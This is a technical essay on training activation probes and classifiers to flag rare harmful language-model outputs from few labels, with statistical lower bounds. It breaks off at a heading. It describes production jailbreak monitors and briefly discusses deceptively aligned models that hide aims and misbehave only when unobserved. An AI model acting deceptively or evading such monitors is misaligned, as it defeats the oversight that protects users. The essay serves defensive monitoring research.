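# Detecting rare harmful AI outputs from a few labelled examples, and what the limits of high-dimensional classification imply

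## The task: flagging rare harmful outputs with few labels

Companies that run large language models screen the models' outputs with classifiers, programs that should flag harmful outputs (positives) and pass harmless ones (negatives). Developers usually train them on thousands of examples of each. A few-label detector is a classifier whose developer has only about 1 to 100 labelled positives. Statisticians have proved that learning from few examples, with many measurements on each, can be hopeless in the worst case, but engineers who monitor language models keep finding that it often works.

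In the running example, a developer's reviewers have verified ten outputs of a new harmful kind. The developer also has thousands of harmless outputs and, for each output of either kind, 4,096 activations, the numbers a language model computes internally at a given layer while reading or writing text. Fitting a detector to this data is easy, but deciding whether to trust it on live traffic is hard because every known harmful output has probably been used in training.

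### Why positives are scarce and negatives are not

Developers want a detector for a new kind of misuse soon after they first see it, when they have the fewest examples to train it on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

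Other positives are rare because training has mostly removed the behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) also raise the possibility that a model may be deceptively aligned, meaning that it hides aims at odds with its developer's and misbehaves only rarely, or only when it expects to get away with it. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored its own coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately provoking bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, so those top-level alerts would have provided no positives for training a scheming detector.

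Labelling is also expensive, because telling a working attack from a security lesson takes an expert. The same problem arises in stroke detection, where labelled scans are scarce because of the cost of domain experts, according to Rohban, Ishwar and colleagues (2013) in *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning*. This cost recurs because each new model and each new area of harm calls for retraining and new labels, as Wu and Wei (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*.

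Negative examples are easier to collect than positive ones. Nearly everything a deployed model writes is harmless, so a random sample of its outputs supplies as many negatives as the developer wants to store, though the sample may include a few harmful outputs that nobody noticed.

### Text classifiers and probes

Developers build detectors in two main ways. One is to fine-tune a second language model, which means training it further, to classify text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for Anthropic's Claude models. They added a small layer to their output classifier and trained it to estimate, at every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete output is to be labelled harmful. The system stops the output as soon as an estimate crosses a threshold. Running the input and output classifiers alongside Claude increased computation by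 23.7%.

The other way is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that a developer trains on the activations of a model whose weights are frozen. The model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A linear probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

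A linear probe gets from a response to a decision in a few steps. While the model writes, one chosen layer yields 4,096 numbers at every token. The developer reduces these to a single list for the whole response, commonly by averaging over the tokens or by keeping only the last one. Call the list x₁ to x₄₀₉₆. The probe has one weight for each entry, plus a constant b called the bias, and its raw score is

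z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the raw score z into a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. The developer sets a threshold beforehand, and a response whose number is above it gets flagged. A response with a raw score of 2 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Systems that must interrupt a response midway compute a score at every token instead. A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training and use a running average in operation.

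The probe learns its weights and bias from the labels, a total of 4,097 numbers in the running example. This is an ordinary size. According to Wu and Wei, a single-layer probe on a model with 7 billion parameters has 3,584 weights, and one on all of its layers has 100,352. Logistic regression, the usual method, adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A mean-difference classifier needs no fitting procedure. Its weights are the average activations of the positives minus those of the negatives, so it scores an input by how far it lies along the line joining the two averages. Tyagi and Heimersheim call it a mass-mean probe.

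### Two systems in production

Anthropic and Google both published accounts of working probes in January 2026. Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, guards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange between user and model. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Because crossing the first threshold only triggers this second check, the threshold can be low without annoying users. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier,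 and the whole system flagged 0.05%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

Anthropic avoided the shortage by training this system mostly on synthetic data. Sharma and colleagues developed the method for the first version. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what counts as harmful and what counts as harmless. A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote queries in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. They created more examples through translation, paraphrase and jailbreak templates, and added benign text to the harmless examples. For the probe in their main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the labels from this method with the scores of a large classifier. They used only about a quarter of the data, because more did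 not help. Even their test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information.

All this depends on being able to define the harm in advance. That is feasible for chemical weapons, because treaties list the substances. But a developer who has ten harmful outputs of an unfamiliar kind may not yet be able to define what they have in common.

Google's probes screen prompts, not outputs, for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose this domain partly because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to defend one. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the 1,928 short attack prompts in the training set, while the 41 multi-turn attacks were synthetic.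 The set also included 1,206 harmless prompts.

Nearly 2,000 attacks is about 200 times as many positives as the developer in the running example has, and Anthropic could generate more or less as many as it wanted. So neither system is evidence that ten positives are enough, but both show that a simple rule on activations can be good enough to use in production when there is enough data.

### A model simple enough to calculate with

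To work out what can be learned from ten positives, statisticians need to assume something about how positives and negatives differ. They usually assume the two-Gaussian model. Suppose that each output had only two activations, so that it could be plotted as a dot on graph paper. The negatives form a cloud that is dense in the middle and thins outward along a bell curve. The positives form a second cloud with the same size, shape and tilt but a different centre. The centres are the class means, and the covariance Σ describes the size, shape and tilt that the clouds share. With 4,096 activations, the model is the same but the plot needs 4,096 axes.

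In a numerical example of the small version, the negatives centre on (0, 0), the positives centre on (1.2, 1.6), and the noise around each centre has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres are then 2 units apart. If the two classes are equally common, the best possible rule separates them with a line halfway between the centres, at right angles to the segment joining them. As a linear probe, this rule has weights of 1.2 and 1.6 and a bias of −2. An output at (2, 0.5) has a raw score of 2.4 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.2, so the rule flags it. The sigmoid of that score, 0.77, is exactly the probability that the output is a positive. This rule is the mean-difference classifier with the true means in place of estimated ones.

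The difficulty depends on the separation Δ, which is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the line joining them. Here Δ is 2, and the classes overlap, so even the best rule makes mistakes. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any rule could reach if the distributions were known exactly. For balanced classes and equal noise in every direction, it is Q(Δ/2), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For Δ = 2, this is 16%. Rohban and colleagues give the general formula, Q(½‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ₊ − μ₋)‖), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the noise covariance. When some directions are noisier than others, the best rule can give more weight to the less noisy ones, and the Bayes error may fall below Q(Δ/2).

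A single error rate is misleading when one class is much rarer than the other. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. Developers therefore report both the true-positive rate, which is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a plain linear probe (one of the weaker designs they tried) caught about 86% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. It also wrongly flagged 11% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, so a false-positive rate means little unless we know which negatives were used to measure it. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, also depends on how rare harmful outputs are.

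Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. The AUROC measures a detector without fixing a threshold: it is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Chance is 0.5, or equivalently a 50% error with balanced classes. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as their "probe error". Under the two-Gaussian model with equal noise in every direction, all of these follow from Δ, provided the means are known:

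| Separation Δ | Bayes error, balanced classes | AUROC | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.998 | 95% |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to put a detector on live traffic. Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a detector in the table misses almost two thirds of the positives at a false-positive rate of 1%.

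However, the developer does not know the means and has to estimate them from examples. Let d be the number of features per example (here, activations) and n the total number of labelled training examples across both classes. The average of ten positives differs from their true mean by roughly √(d/10) noise standard deviations. This error is about 0.4 with two features, which is small compared with a distance of 2 between the class means, but about 20 with 4,096 features. The estimate of the negative mean is far more accurate because it uses thousands of examples. In the running example, n is therefore large, but almost all the examples come from one class. If the developer balanced the classes by keeping only ten negatives, n would be 20, compared with d = 4,096.

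The minimax error includes this difficulty, which the Bayes error leaves out by assuming that the learning is already done. It is defined over a family of problems, such as every placement of the two means that gives the same Δ. Each learning rule is judged by its error on the problem where that error, averaged over possible training sets, is highest. The minimax error is the lowest worst-case error that any rule achieves. Rohban and colleagues proved that when d far exceeds n, it can be no better than a coin toss even where the Bayes error is close to zero. Their result concerns the worst case for a learner who knows nothing beforehand about where the means lie, and a real harm need not be the worst case.

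## What the impossibility theorems prove

Impossibility theorems about learning differ mainly in how much they assume about the problem. The oldest ones allow any relation between inputs and labels, so it is fairly easy to reply that real problems are easier. The theorem of Rohban and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it assumes the two-Gaussian model with equal noise in every direction, which is about as favourable a setting as a developer could hope for, and the error still ends up at chance.

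### Averaging over every labelling

Wolpert (1996) proved the no-free-lunch theorem, the best known of the older results, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. The theorem shows that all learning rules have the same error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs. With two classes, the average error is 50%.

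Suppose that an output has only three yes-or-no features, so a classifier can receive only eight different inputs, and that a developer has labels for five of them. The other three inputs could have 2³ = 8 combinations of labels, and the five known labels rule out none of these. Each unseen input is positive in four of the combinations and negative in the other four, so the known labels do not help to predict it, and any prediction is right in four cases and wrong in four.

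Developers often choose between candidate detectors by cross-validation, which means training each candidate on part of the data, testing it on the rest and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation is the same procedure, except that it keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert's theorem implies that the two have the same average error, which suggests that the average includes many possible worlds very unlike ours.

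Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, made that objection precise. They measured the complexity of a set of labels by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all labellings drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, and at most about one in a thousand has a description 11 or more bits shorter than the plain list of labels. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and many data tables, the results were mostly well below the length of the plain list. They also rearranged tables from unrelated fields into pictures and gave them to networks designed for images, which still predicted the labels well. They concluded that real problems share much structure, and that in debates about which assumptions to build into a model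 "the no free lunch theorems should play no part".

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average over problems as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. Wolpert points out, in discussing search algorithms, that showing real problems to be non-uniform does not establish which algorithm to use. A preference for short programs is one more assumption about the world, though perhaps a good one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) instead place the assumption in a model. They argue that many standard algorithms take such a model as an input alongside the data, and that an algorithm can be justified relative to that model.

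So both sides accept that learning depends on assumptions that match the problem. For a few-label detector, the question is whether a general assumption, such as simplicity, is strong enough with only 20 labels. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, its true error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error with a probability above 99%. With 20 examples, the same formula gives a margin of 76 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

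### Lower bounds from the VC dimension

A developer who trains a linear probe assumes that some linear rule separates positives from negatives reasonably well. With few examples, this assumption rules out very little. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in all eight ways if they are not in a row, but it cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Linear rules on d features have a VC dimension of d + 1, which is 4,097 in the running example. Some linear rule will almost always fit 20 training examples perfectly, even if coin tosses decided their labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe has learned anything.

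*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, proves that a learning rule needs at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples to bring its error down to ε, where V is the VC dimension of the set of possible classifiers. For linear classifiers on 4,096 features, V is 4,097, so the minimum is 2,560 examples for an error of 5% and 12,800 for an error of 1%. With fewer, every learning rule has some distribution of inputs and some true linear labelling on which its error exceeds ε with a probability of at least 1%. The bound holds for ε up to 1/8, however much computing power is available.

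The proof applies the no-free-lunch argument to V points that linear rules can label in every possible way. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other V − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Coin tosses decide the labels of those V − 1 points. If the training set is too small, there is a fair chance that it contains at most half of them. When this happens, any rule gets half of the unseen points wrong on average, so it errs on an average of at least a quarter of the V − 1 points, and its average error is at least 8ε/4 = 2ε. Since the error on these points cannot exceed 8ε, it must be above ε more than one time in seven.

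*Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) raised the minimum by a factor of 8/3, from the 2,560 examples above to about 6,800. It also covered problems where the classes overlap and even the best linear rule has some error L. In the worst case, once n is large enough, a learned rule's error exceeds L by on the order of √(L(V − 1)/n). Devroye and Lugosi note that the worst-case distributions change with n, so no single problem is this hard at every sample size.

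Rohban and colleagues call such bounds pessimistic because they depend on contrived distributions. For the bound to apply in full to the running example, the activations would have to take only 4,097 distinct values, and knowing the label of one value could not help predict the label of any other. If those values were equally likely, 20 examples would leave at least 4,077 of them unseen, and the average error would be at least 49.8%. But real activations rarely repeat exactly, and outputs with similar activations tend to have the same label.

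The VC dimension, V, also appears in guarantees that a linear rule's error on new data is probably close to its training error when there are many more training examples than V. Wolpert warns against reading too much into these results, partly because they count inputs already in the training set when measuring error, and partly because they hold the true labelling fixed while the training set varies. The dispute hardly matters for a few-label detector, because 20 examples are too few for the guarantees to be informative when V is 4,097.

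### The theorem for two Gaussian clouds

Rohban and colleagues replaced the contrived distributions with an ordinary one. The mean of the positives is at h and the mean of the negatives is at −h, where h is a list of d numbers with length 1. Each output has the form

X = Yh + Z,

where the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and Z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of β = 2/Δ in every direction. The two means are 2 units apart, so the separation is 2/β = Δ and the Bayes error is Q(Δ/2). The developer may know everything here except h. That includes the noise level, the separation, the balance between the classes and the point midway between the means, none of which a developer would know exactly in practice.

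The theorem concerns what happens as the number of features grows faster than the number of labelled examples. Choose any learning rule for each d and n. Hold Δ fixed, let d go to infinity and let n/d go to zero. Then

lim inf max_h Pr(prediction for X₀ ≠ Y₀) ≥ 1/2,

where X₀ is a new output, Y₀ is its label, and the probability covers the random draw of the training set as well as that of the new output. In other words, the worst-case error over all directions h cannot settle anywhere below 50%. Since a coin toss achieves 50%, this is also the limit of the minimax error.

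The theorem holds for any fixed separation Δ, however large. At Δ = 10, for example, the best possible rule errs only about three times in ten million. The number of examples n can also grow, for instance as the square root of d. Earlier studies had let the Bayes error shrink to zero, kept n in proportion to d, or considered only particular kinds of classifier. Rohban and colleagues held the Bayes error constant and proved their result for every learning rule, including nonlinear ones.

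The first corollary extends the theorem to any larger family of problems that contains this one. For example, if the developer does not know the covariance, the family is larger, so its worst case is at least as bad.

### How the proof works

The proof starts by drawing h at random, with every direction equally likely. A rule's worst error over all directions is at least as high as its average error, so it is enough to show that the average is high. The average is also easier to analyse, because once h has a known probability distribution there is a single best rule, which gives each new output the label that is more probable given the training set.

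The next step is to find that rule. For a given h, the probability of the training outputs x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ is proportional to the product of the terms

exp(−‖xᵢ − yᵢh‖² / 2β²).

The square expands to ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖h‖² − 2yᵢ(xᵢ·h). Only the third term can affect the choice, because the first does not involve h or the label and the second is always 1. Without the first two terms, the product is exp(h·S/β²), where S is the sum of all the outputs, each multiplied by its label, including the new output x₀ with a trial label of +1 or −1. The average over h weights all directions equally, so it depends only on the length of S, and it increases with that length. The best rule is therefore to try both labels on x₀ and keep the one that makes S longer.

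Let A be the training set's contribution to the sum, which is the total of the positives minus the total of the negatives. The rule compares the lengths of A + x₀ and A − x₀. The first is longer exactly when x₀·A is above zero, so the rule flags an output when it lies on the same side as A. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, A points along the line joining the two averages, and the best rule is the mean-difference classifier. No classifier trained on the same examples, including a logistic regression or a neural network, can beat it on average over directions.

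To find how often this rule errs, we first divide A by n. This gives h + V, where V is the average noise in the training outputs, with signs flipped for the negatives. V has variance β²/n in each of the d directions, so the error along h is modest and shrinks as n grows. But the squared length of V, summed over all d directions, is about β²d/n, which goes to infinity. The estimate is then the true direction h, which has length 1, plus a far longer error that could point almost anywhere.

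If φ is the angle between the estimate and h, the rule's error is

Q(cos φ / β) = Q(Δ cos φ / 2).

A perfect estimate has an angle of 0° and gives the Bayes error. As V gets longer, the angle approaches 90°, its cosine approaches 0, and the error approaches Q(0), which is one half.

With 20 balanced examples and a separation of 4, the typical angle grows from about 48° with 100 features to 82° with 4,096. It would be 88° with the 100,352 weights of the all-layer probe that Wu and Wei describe.

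### Most directions are hard

The VC bounds are open to the objection that the worst case may never come up. That objection is much weaker here, because the proof bounds the average error over all directions, and that average would be low if only a few contrived directions were hard. For the mean-difference classifier, the error is the same for every direction h, because rotating the whole problem rotates the estimate with it.

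Maurer and Pontil, in *A Uniform Lower Error Bound for Half-Space Learning*, proved a similar result for linear labellings of inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If rotating the data only rotates the rule an algorithm learns, their lower bound on its error applies to every true linear rule, including the one the developer faces. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights meets this condition, but algorithms that select a few features do not, because a rotation mixes the features together.

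A developer could deliberately favour some directions over others, but the second corollary of Rohban and colleagues limits what this can achieve. Suppose the developer knows that h is in a set H of candidate directions. If H's share of the sphere does not shrink to zero as d grows, the worst-case error over H is still at least one half in the limit, which is no better than chance.

Their version of the corollary adds the condition that the rule's worst-case error over the whole sphere tends to exactly one half. Without it, their argument would not exclude a rule that does well on half of the sphere and worse than a coin toss on the other half. Such rules are excluded anyway, because a function that changes slowly over a high-dimensional sphere is close to its average almost everywhere. A rule's error changes slowly with h, since moving h slightly hardly changes the probabilities of the possible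 training sets. With d = 4,096, n = 20 and Δ = 4, this argument shows that no rule can beat its own average error by 20 percentage points on more than about 2% of directions.

In high dimensions, fairly rough knowledge of h is enough to confine it to a vanishing share of the sphere. If the developer knows a direction within 60° of h, scoring outputs along it keeps at least half of the separation without any labelled examples, and at Δ = 4 the error is at most 16%. In 4,096 dimensions, knowing such a direction confines h to less than one part in 10²⁵⁷ of the sphere.

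But a small share is not sufficient. Suppose the developer learns that h has zeros in a particular half of its entries. The remaining candidates have a share of exactly zero, so the condition holds. But the problem is now the original one with d/2 features instead of d, and n/(d/2) still goes to zero, so the error still goes to one half. To be useful, prior knowledge has to leave few enough unknowns for n examples to determine.

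Rohban and colleagues give two sets of directions for which this happens. In the first, the sizes of the entries of h, sorted from largest to smallest, decrease exponentially. In the second, they decrease as a power of their rank, faster than one over the square root of the rank. In both cases, a developer can shrink the small entries of the estimate to zero and reach the Bayes error in the limit, even if d grows almost exponentially with n.

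### Fisher's rule and the cost of estimating the noise

So far we have assumed that the noise is equal in every direction and that the developer knows this. Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, and the standard way to handle this is Fisher's linear discriminant. Its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the difference between the class means multiplied by the inverse of the noise covariance, which gives less weight to the noisier directions. If the means and the covariance are known exactly, the rule achieves the Bayes error.

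The covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Ten examples per class vary in only 18 directions once the class averages are subtracted. The estimated covariance is zero in all the other directions, so it has no inverse. The usual substitute for the inverse, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, inverts the covariance within those 18 directions and ignores the other 4,078.

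Bickel and Levina (2004) proved in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* that the worst-case error of this rule goes to one half when d/n goes to infinity. Their proof needs only the case where the noise really is equal in every direction. The 18 directions are then unrelated to where the means lie. In the example, the part of the mean difference within those directions has about √(18/4,096), or 7%, of the full length, and Fisher's rule discards the rest.

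This result is striking because the means are easy to estimate. Bickel and Levina assumed that the features come in a known order and that the later ones matter less and less, at a known rate. This strong structural assumption lets a developer estimate the means accurately even when d is far above n, so the failure comes entirely from the covariance.

Under the same assumption, a cruder rule does well. Naive Bayes estimates the variance of each feature separately and ignores all correlations. Let c be the smallest separation allowed, measured so that the Bayes error is Q(c/2), and let r be the largest possible ratio between the highest and lowest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when the features are uncorrelated. Provided that n grows faster than the logarithm of d, the worst-case error of naive Bayes tends to

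Q(c√r / (1 + r)).

For c = 4, this error is 2.3% when r = 1, the same as the Bayes error, and 24% when r = 30. Bickel and Levina estimate r at about 30 for a set of leukaemia data, on which naive Bayes did much better than Fisher's rule. If r grows without limit, naive Bayes also does no better than chance in the worst case. This happens, for instance, when every feature has the same positive correlation with every other, because r then increases with d.

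*Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) extends Bickel and Levina's theorem. It reports that Fisher's rule fails to reach the Bayes error even when n/d merely stays below some constant less than 1. However, *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that the theorem's proof depends on the pseudoinverse and does not apply to covariance estimates that have a true inverse. A developer can get such an estimate by adding a small constant to every variance. Bickel and Levina's theorem is therefore a warning only against using the pseudoinverse. The theorem of Rohban and colleagues covers every rule, but only when the developer knows nothing about h.

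### What the theorem leaves open

Rohban and colleagues caution that their proof technique may not work for non-Gaussian data. Even for Gaussian data, their theorem leaves open several questions that matter to developers.

- The theorem describes a limit, and a real detector has a fixed d and n. With 4,096 features and 20 examples the error is somewhere between the Bayes error and 50%, and a formula can place it. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021), in *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, derived matching upper and lower bounds on the minimax error that hold without taking a limit.

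- The separation stays fixed while d grows. If extra features bring extra signal, Δ grows as well, and growth in proportion to the fourth root of d/n is enough to keep the error below one half. Adding layers to a probe could help or hurt, depending on how much signal they contribute.

- The developer in the theorem has no unlabelled data apart from the output to be classified. In this model, outputs vary more along h than in any other direction, so a large enough unlabelled collection would reveal the line on which the means lie, and a few labels would show which end is positive. This works much less well for rare harms. The extra variance along h is 1 when the classes are balanced and only 0.004 when one output in a thousand is harmful.

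- The theorem treats all directions as equally plausible. A developer may have good reason to think that only a few features matter, or that a new harm resembles an old one. The activations themselves come from a model that has learned to represent the meaning of text, so the directions that separate one kind of content from another are unlikely to be a uniform draw from the sphere.

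## Calculating whether the limit applies to a given detector

Under the two-Gaussian model, a short calculation gives the approximate error of a mean-difference classifier from the number of labels n, the separation Δ and the effective dimension D. The effective dimension can be far below or far above the number of features.

### The error of the mean-difference classifier

Place the origin midway between the class means, so that the positives have mean θ and the negatives have mean −θ. Both classes have noise covariance Σ, and half of the n labels are positive. To train the classifier, the developer flips the sign of every negative and averages all n examples. The average is θ + ξ, where ξ is the noise that has not averaged out, with covariance Σ/n. A new positive is θ + w, where w is its own noise, and its score is

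(θ + ξ)·(θ + w) = ‖θ‖² + θ·w + ξ·θ + ξ·w.

The term ‖θ‖² is the signal. The term θ·w is the new output's noise along the line joining the means. Its variance is θᵀΣθ, and it would remain even if the developer knew the means exactly. The term ξ·θ has a variance n times smaller, so we can drop it. The term ξ·w is the dot product of the estimate's noise and the new output's noise. Every direction contributes to it, whether or not the classes differ there, and its variance is Tr(Σ²)/n. Tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared noise variances along the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions with uncorrelated noise.

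The classifier errs on a positive when the score falls below zero. If we treat the total noise as Gaussian,

error ≈ Q(‖θ‖² / √(θᵀΣθ + Tr(Σ²)/n)).

Let σ² be the noise variance along the line joining the means, so that Δ = 2‖θ‖/σ, and define the effective dimension as D = Tr(Σ²)/σ⁴. The formula becomes

error ≈ Q((Δ/2) / √(1 + 4D/(nΔ²))).

With equal noise in every direction, D equals d. As n grows, the square root approaches 1 and the formula gives the Bayes error, Q(Δ/2). With fewer labels, the detector performs as it would if the class means were known exactly but the classes were only Δ/√(1 + 4D/(nΔ²)) apart. The other measures of performance follow from this reduced separation. For example, the AUROC is about 1 − Q(√2·t), where t is the number inside Q in the error formula.

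| Δ | D | n | Error | AUROC | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any | means known | 2.3% | 0.998 | 95% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 20 | 39% | 0.65 | 4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 200 | 21% | 0.87 | 24% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 2,000 | 5% | 0.99 | 82% |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 6% | 0.99 | 79% |
| 8 | 4,096 | 20 | 14% | 0.94 | 43% |

With 20 labels and equal noise, the detector is somewhat better than a coin toss but useless in practice, because it catches only 4% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. Labels and dimension matter only through the ratio D/n, so cutting D from 4,096 to 50 helps as much as collecting about 82 times as many labels. The separation Δ matters more. While estimation noise dominates, doubling Δ helps as much as collecting about 16 times as many labels.

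A useful threshold is n = 4D/Δ² labels, where estimating the means adds as much noise as the outputs already contain. For Δ = 4, this is 1,024 labels when D is 4,096 and about 13 when D is 50, and the error is 8% in both cases.

When the noise is equal, no rule has a lower worst-case error than the mean-difference classifier. The minimax error for 4,096 features, 20 labels and a separation of 4 is therefore also 39%, to the accuracy of the approximation.

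A formula that uses the same quantities has predicted errors well on real network activations, though for images. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, averaged the activations of one, two or five pictures of each of two objects, then assigned each new picture to the object whose average was nearer. Across all pairs of objects from a large image collection, the measured errors closely matched the formula's predictions. Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules did no better than this classifier.

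### Minimax bounds when the noise is unequal

Minsker and colleagues derived bounds for noise whose variance differs between directions and is unknown to the learner. They describe the noise by its effective rank, r = Tr(Σ²)/‖Σ‖², where ‖Σ‖ is the variance in the noisiest direction. When the variance is the same in every direction, r equals the dimension d.

Their Δ is not the separation used here. It is the distance from the midpoint to one class mean, in standard deviations of the noisiest direction. Calling it s, we have s = Δ/2 when the noise is equal in every direction. For problems with a given r and a separation of at least s, they proved that the minimax error lies between two expressions of the form

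C·exp(−c·s⁴/(s² + r/n)),

which differ only in the constants C and c. Substituting Δ/2 for s and D for r turns the exponent into −c·t², with t the number inside Q in the error formula. Since Q(t) shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), the two results agree in form. Minsker and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, so their bounds show how the error scales but cannot supply a percentage. For equal noise they quote an earlier, sharper result in which c is one half, as in the formula.

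The upper bound comes from the mean-difference classifier, which therefore has the best possible worst-case scaling without using any information about Σ. But a low r doesn't guarantee an easy problem, because D = r·(‖Σ‖/σ²)². D equals r only if the means differ along a direction with the most noise. If the harm shows up in a less noisy direction, D is larger than r, possibly by a factor of thousands. The bounds account for this through s, which is small when the distance between the means is small compared with the largest noise.

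### Several numbers called effective rank

Researchers who measure how concentrated activations are mostly report other statistics, and none of them can stand in for D. Suppose that one direction out of 4,096 has a noise variance of 100 and each of the others has a variance of 1. The usual definitions then give very different values:

| Statistic | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D, if the means differ along a quiet direction | Tr(Σ²)/σ⁴ with σ² = 1 | 14,095 |
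| D, if they differ along the noisy direction | Tr(Σ²)/σ⁴ with σ² = 100 | 1.4 |
| r, as in the minimax bounds | Tr(Σ²)/‖Σ‖² | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²) | 1,249 |
| Entropy effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the variance shares | 3,760 |
| RankMe, centred version | the same with standard deviations instead of variances | 4,082 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | number of principal directions, largest first | 3,887 |

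The participation ratio and the entropy effective rank both range from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to d, when the variance is equal in all d directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that they can differ when many small variances add up, because the entropy is more sensitive to them.

Papers also use the same name for different quantities. Wang (2026) points out in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* that RankMe originally used the singular values of the activations without subtracting their mean, whereas *Spectral Lens* (2026) uses the name for the entropy of covariance eigenvalues. On one middle layer with 1,024 activations, Wang found a RankMe of 120 and an entropy effective rank of 1.06. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports an effective rank of 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 activations per layer,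 but that number describes how changes at the first layer propagate to the last, not how activations vary between outputs.

The participation ratio (PR) is the easiest of these to misread. If the noise along the line joining the means is average for the layer, then D = d²/PR, so a low PR makes D larger than d. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured a PR of about 10 in the middle layers of small language models with 768 activations, rising to 70 or more at the last layer. With a PR of 10 and average noise along the line, D would be about 59,000. The line would have to be about nine times as noisy as the average direction to bring D below 768.

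Li and colleagues state that higher-dimensional activations are better for learning from few examples. This seems to contradict the error formula, but they hold fixed the ratio of the distance between the means to the total spread of a class, so spreading the same variance over more directions reduces the noise in each one. For example, with two means 4 units apart, a total noise variance of 4,096 and 20 labels, spreading the variance evenly over 4,096 directions gives a Δ of 4 and an error of 39%. Confining it to 50 directions that include the line joining the means lowers D to 50, but it also lowers Δ to 0.44, and the error rises to 49%. D is therefore informative only together with Δ.

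### How concentrated activations are

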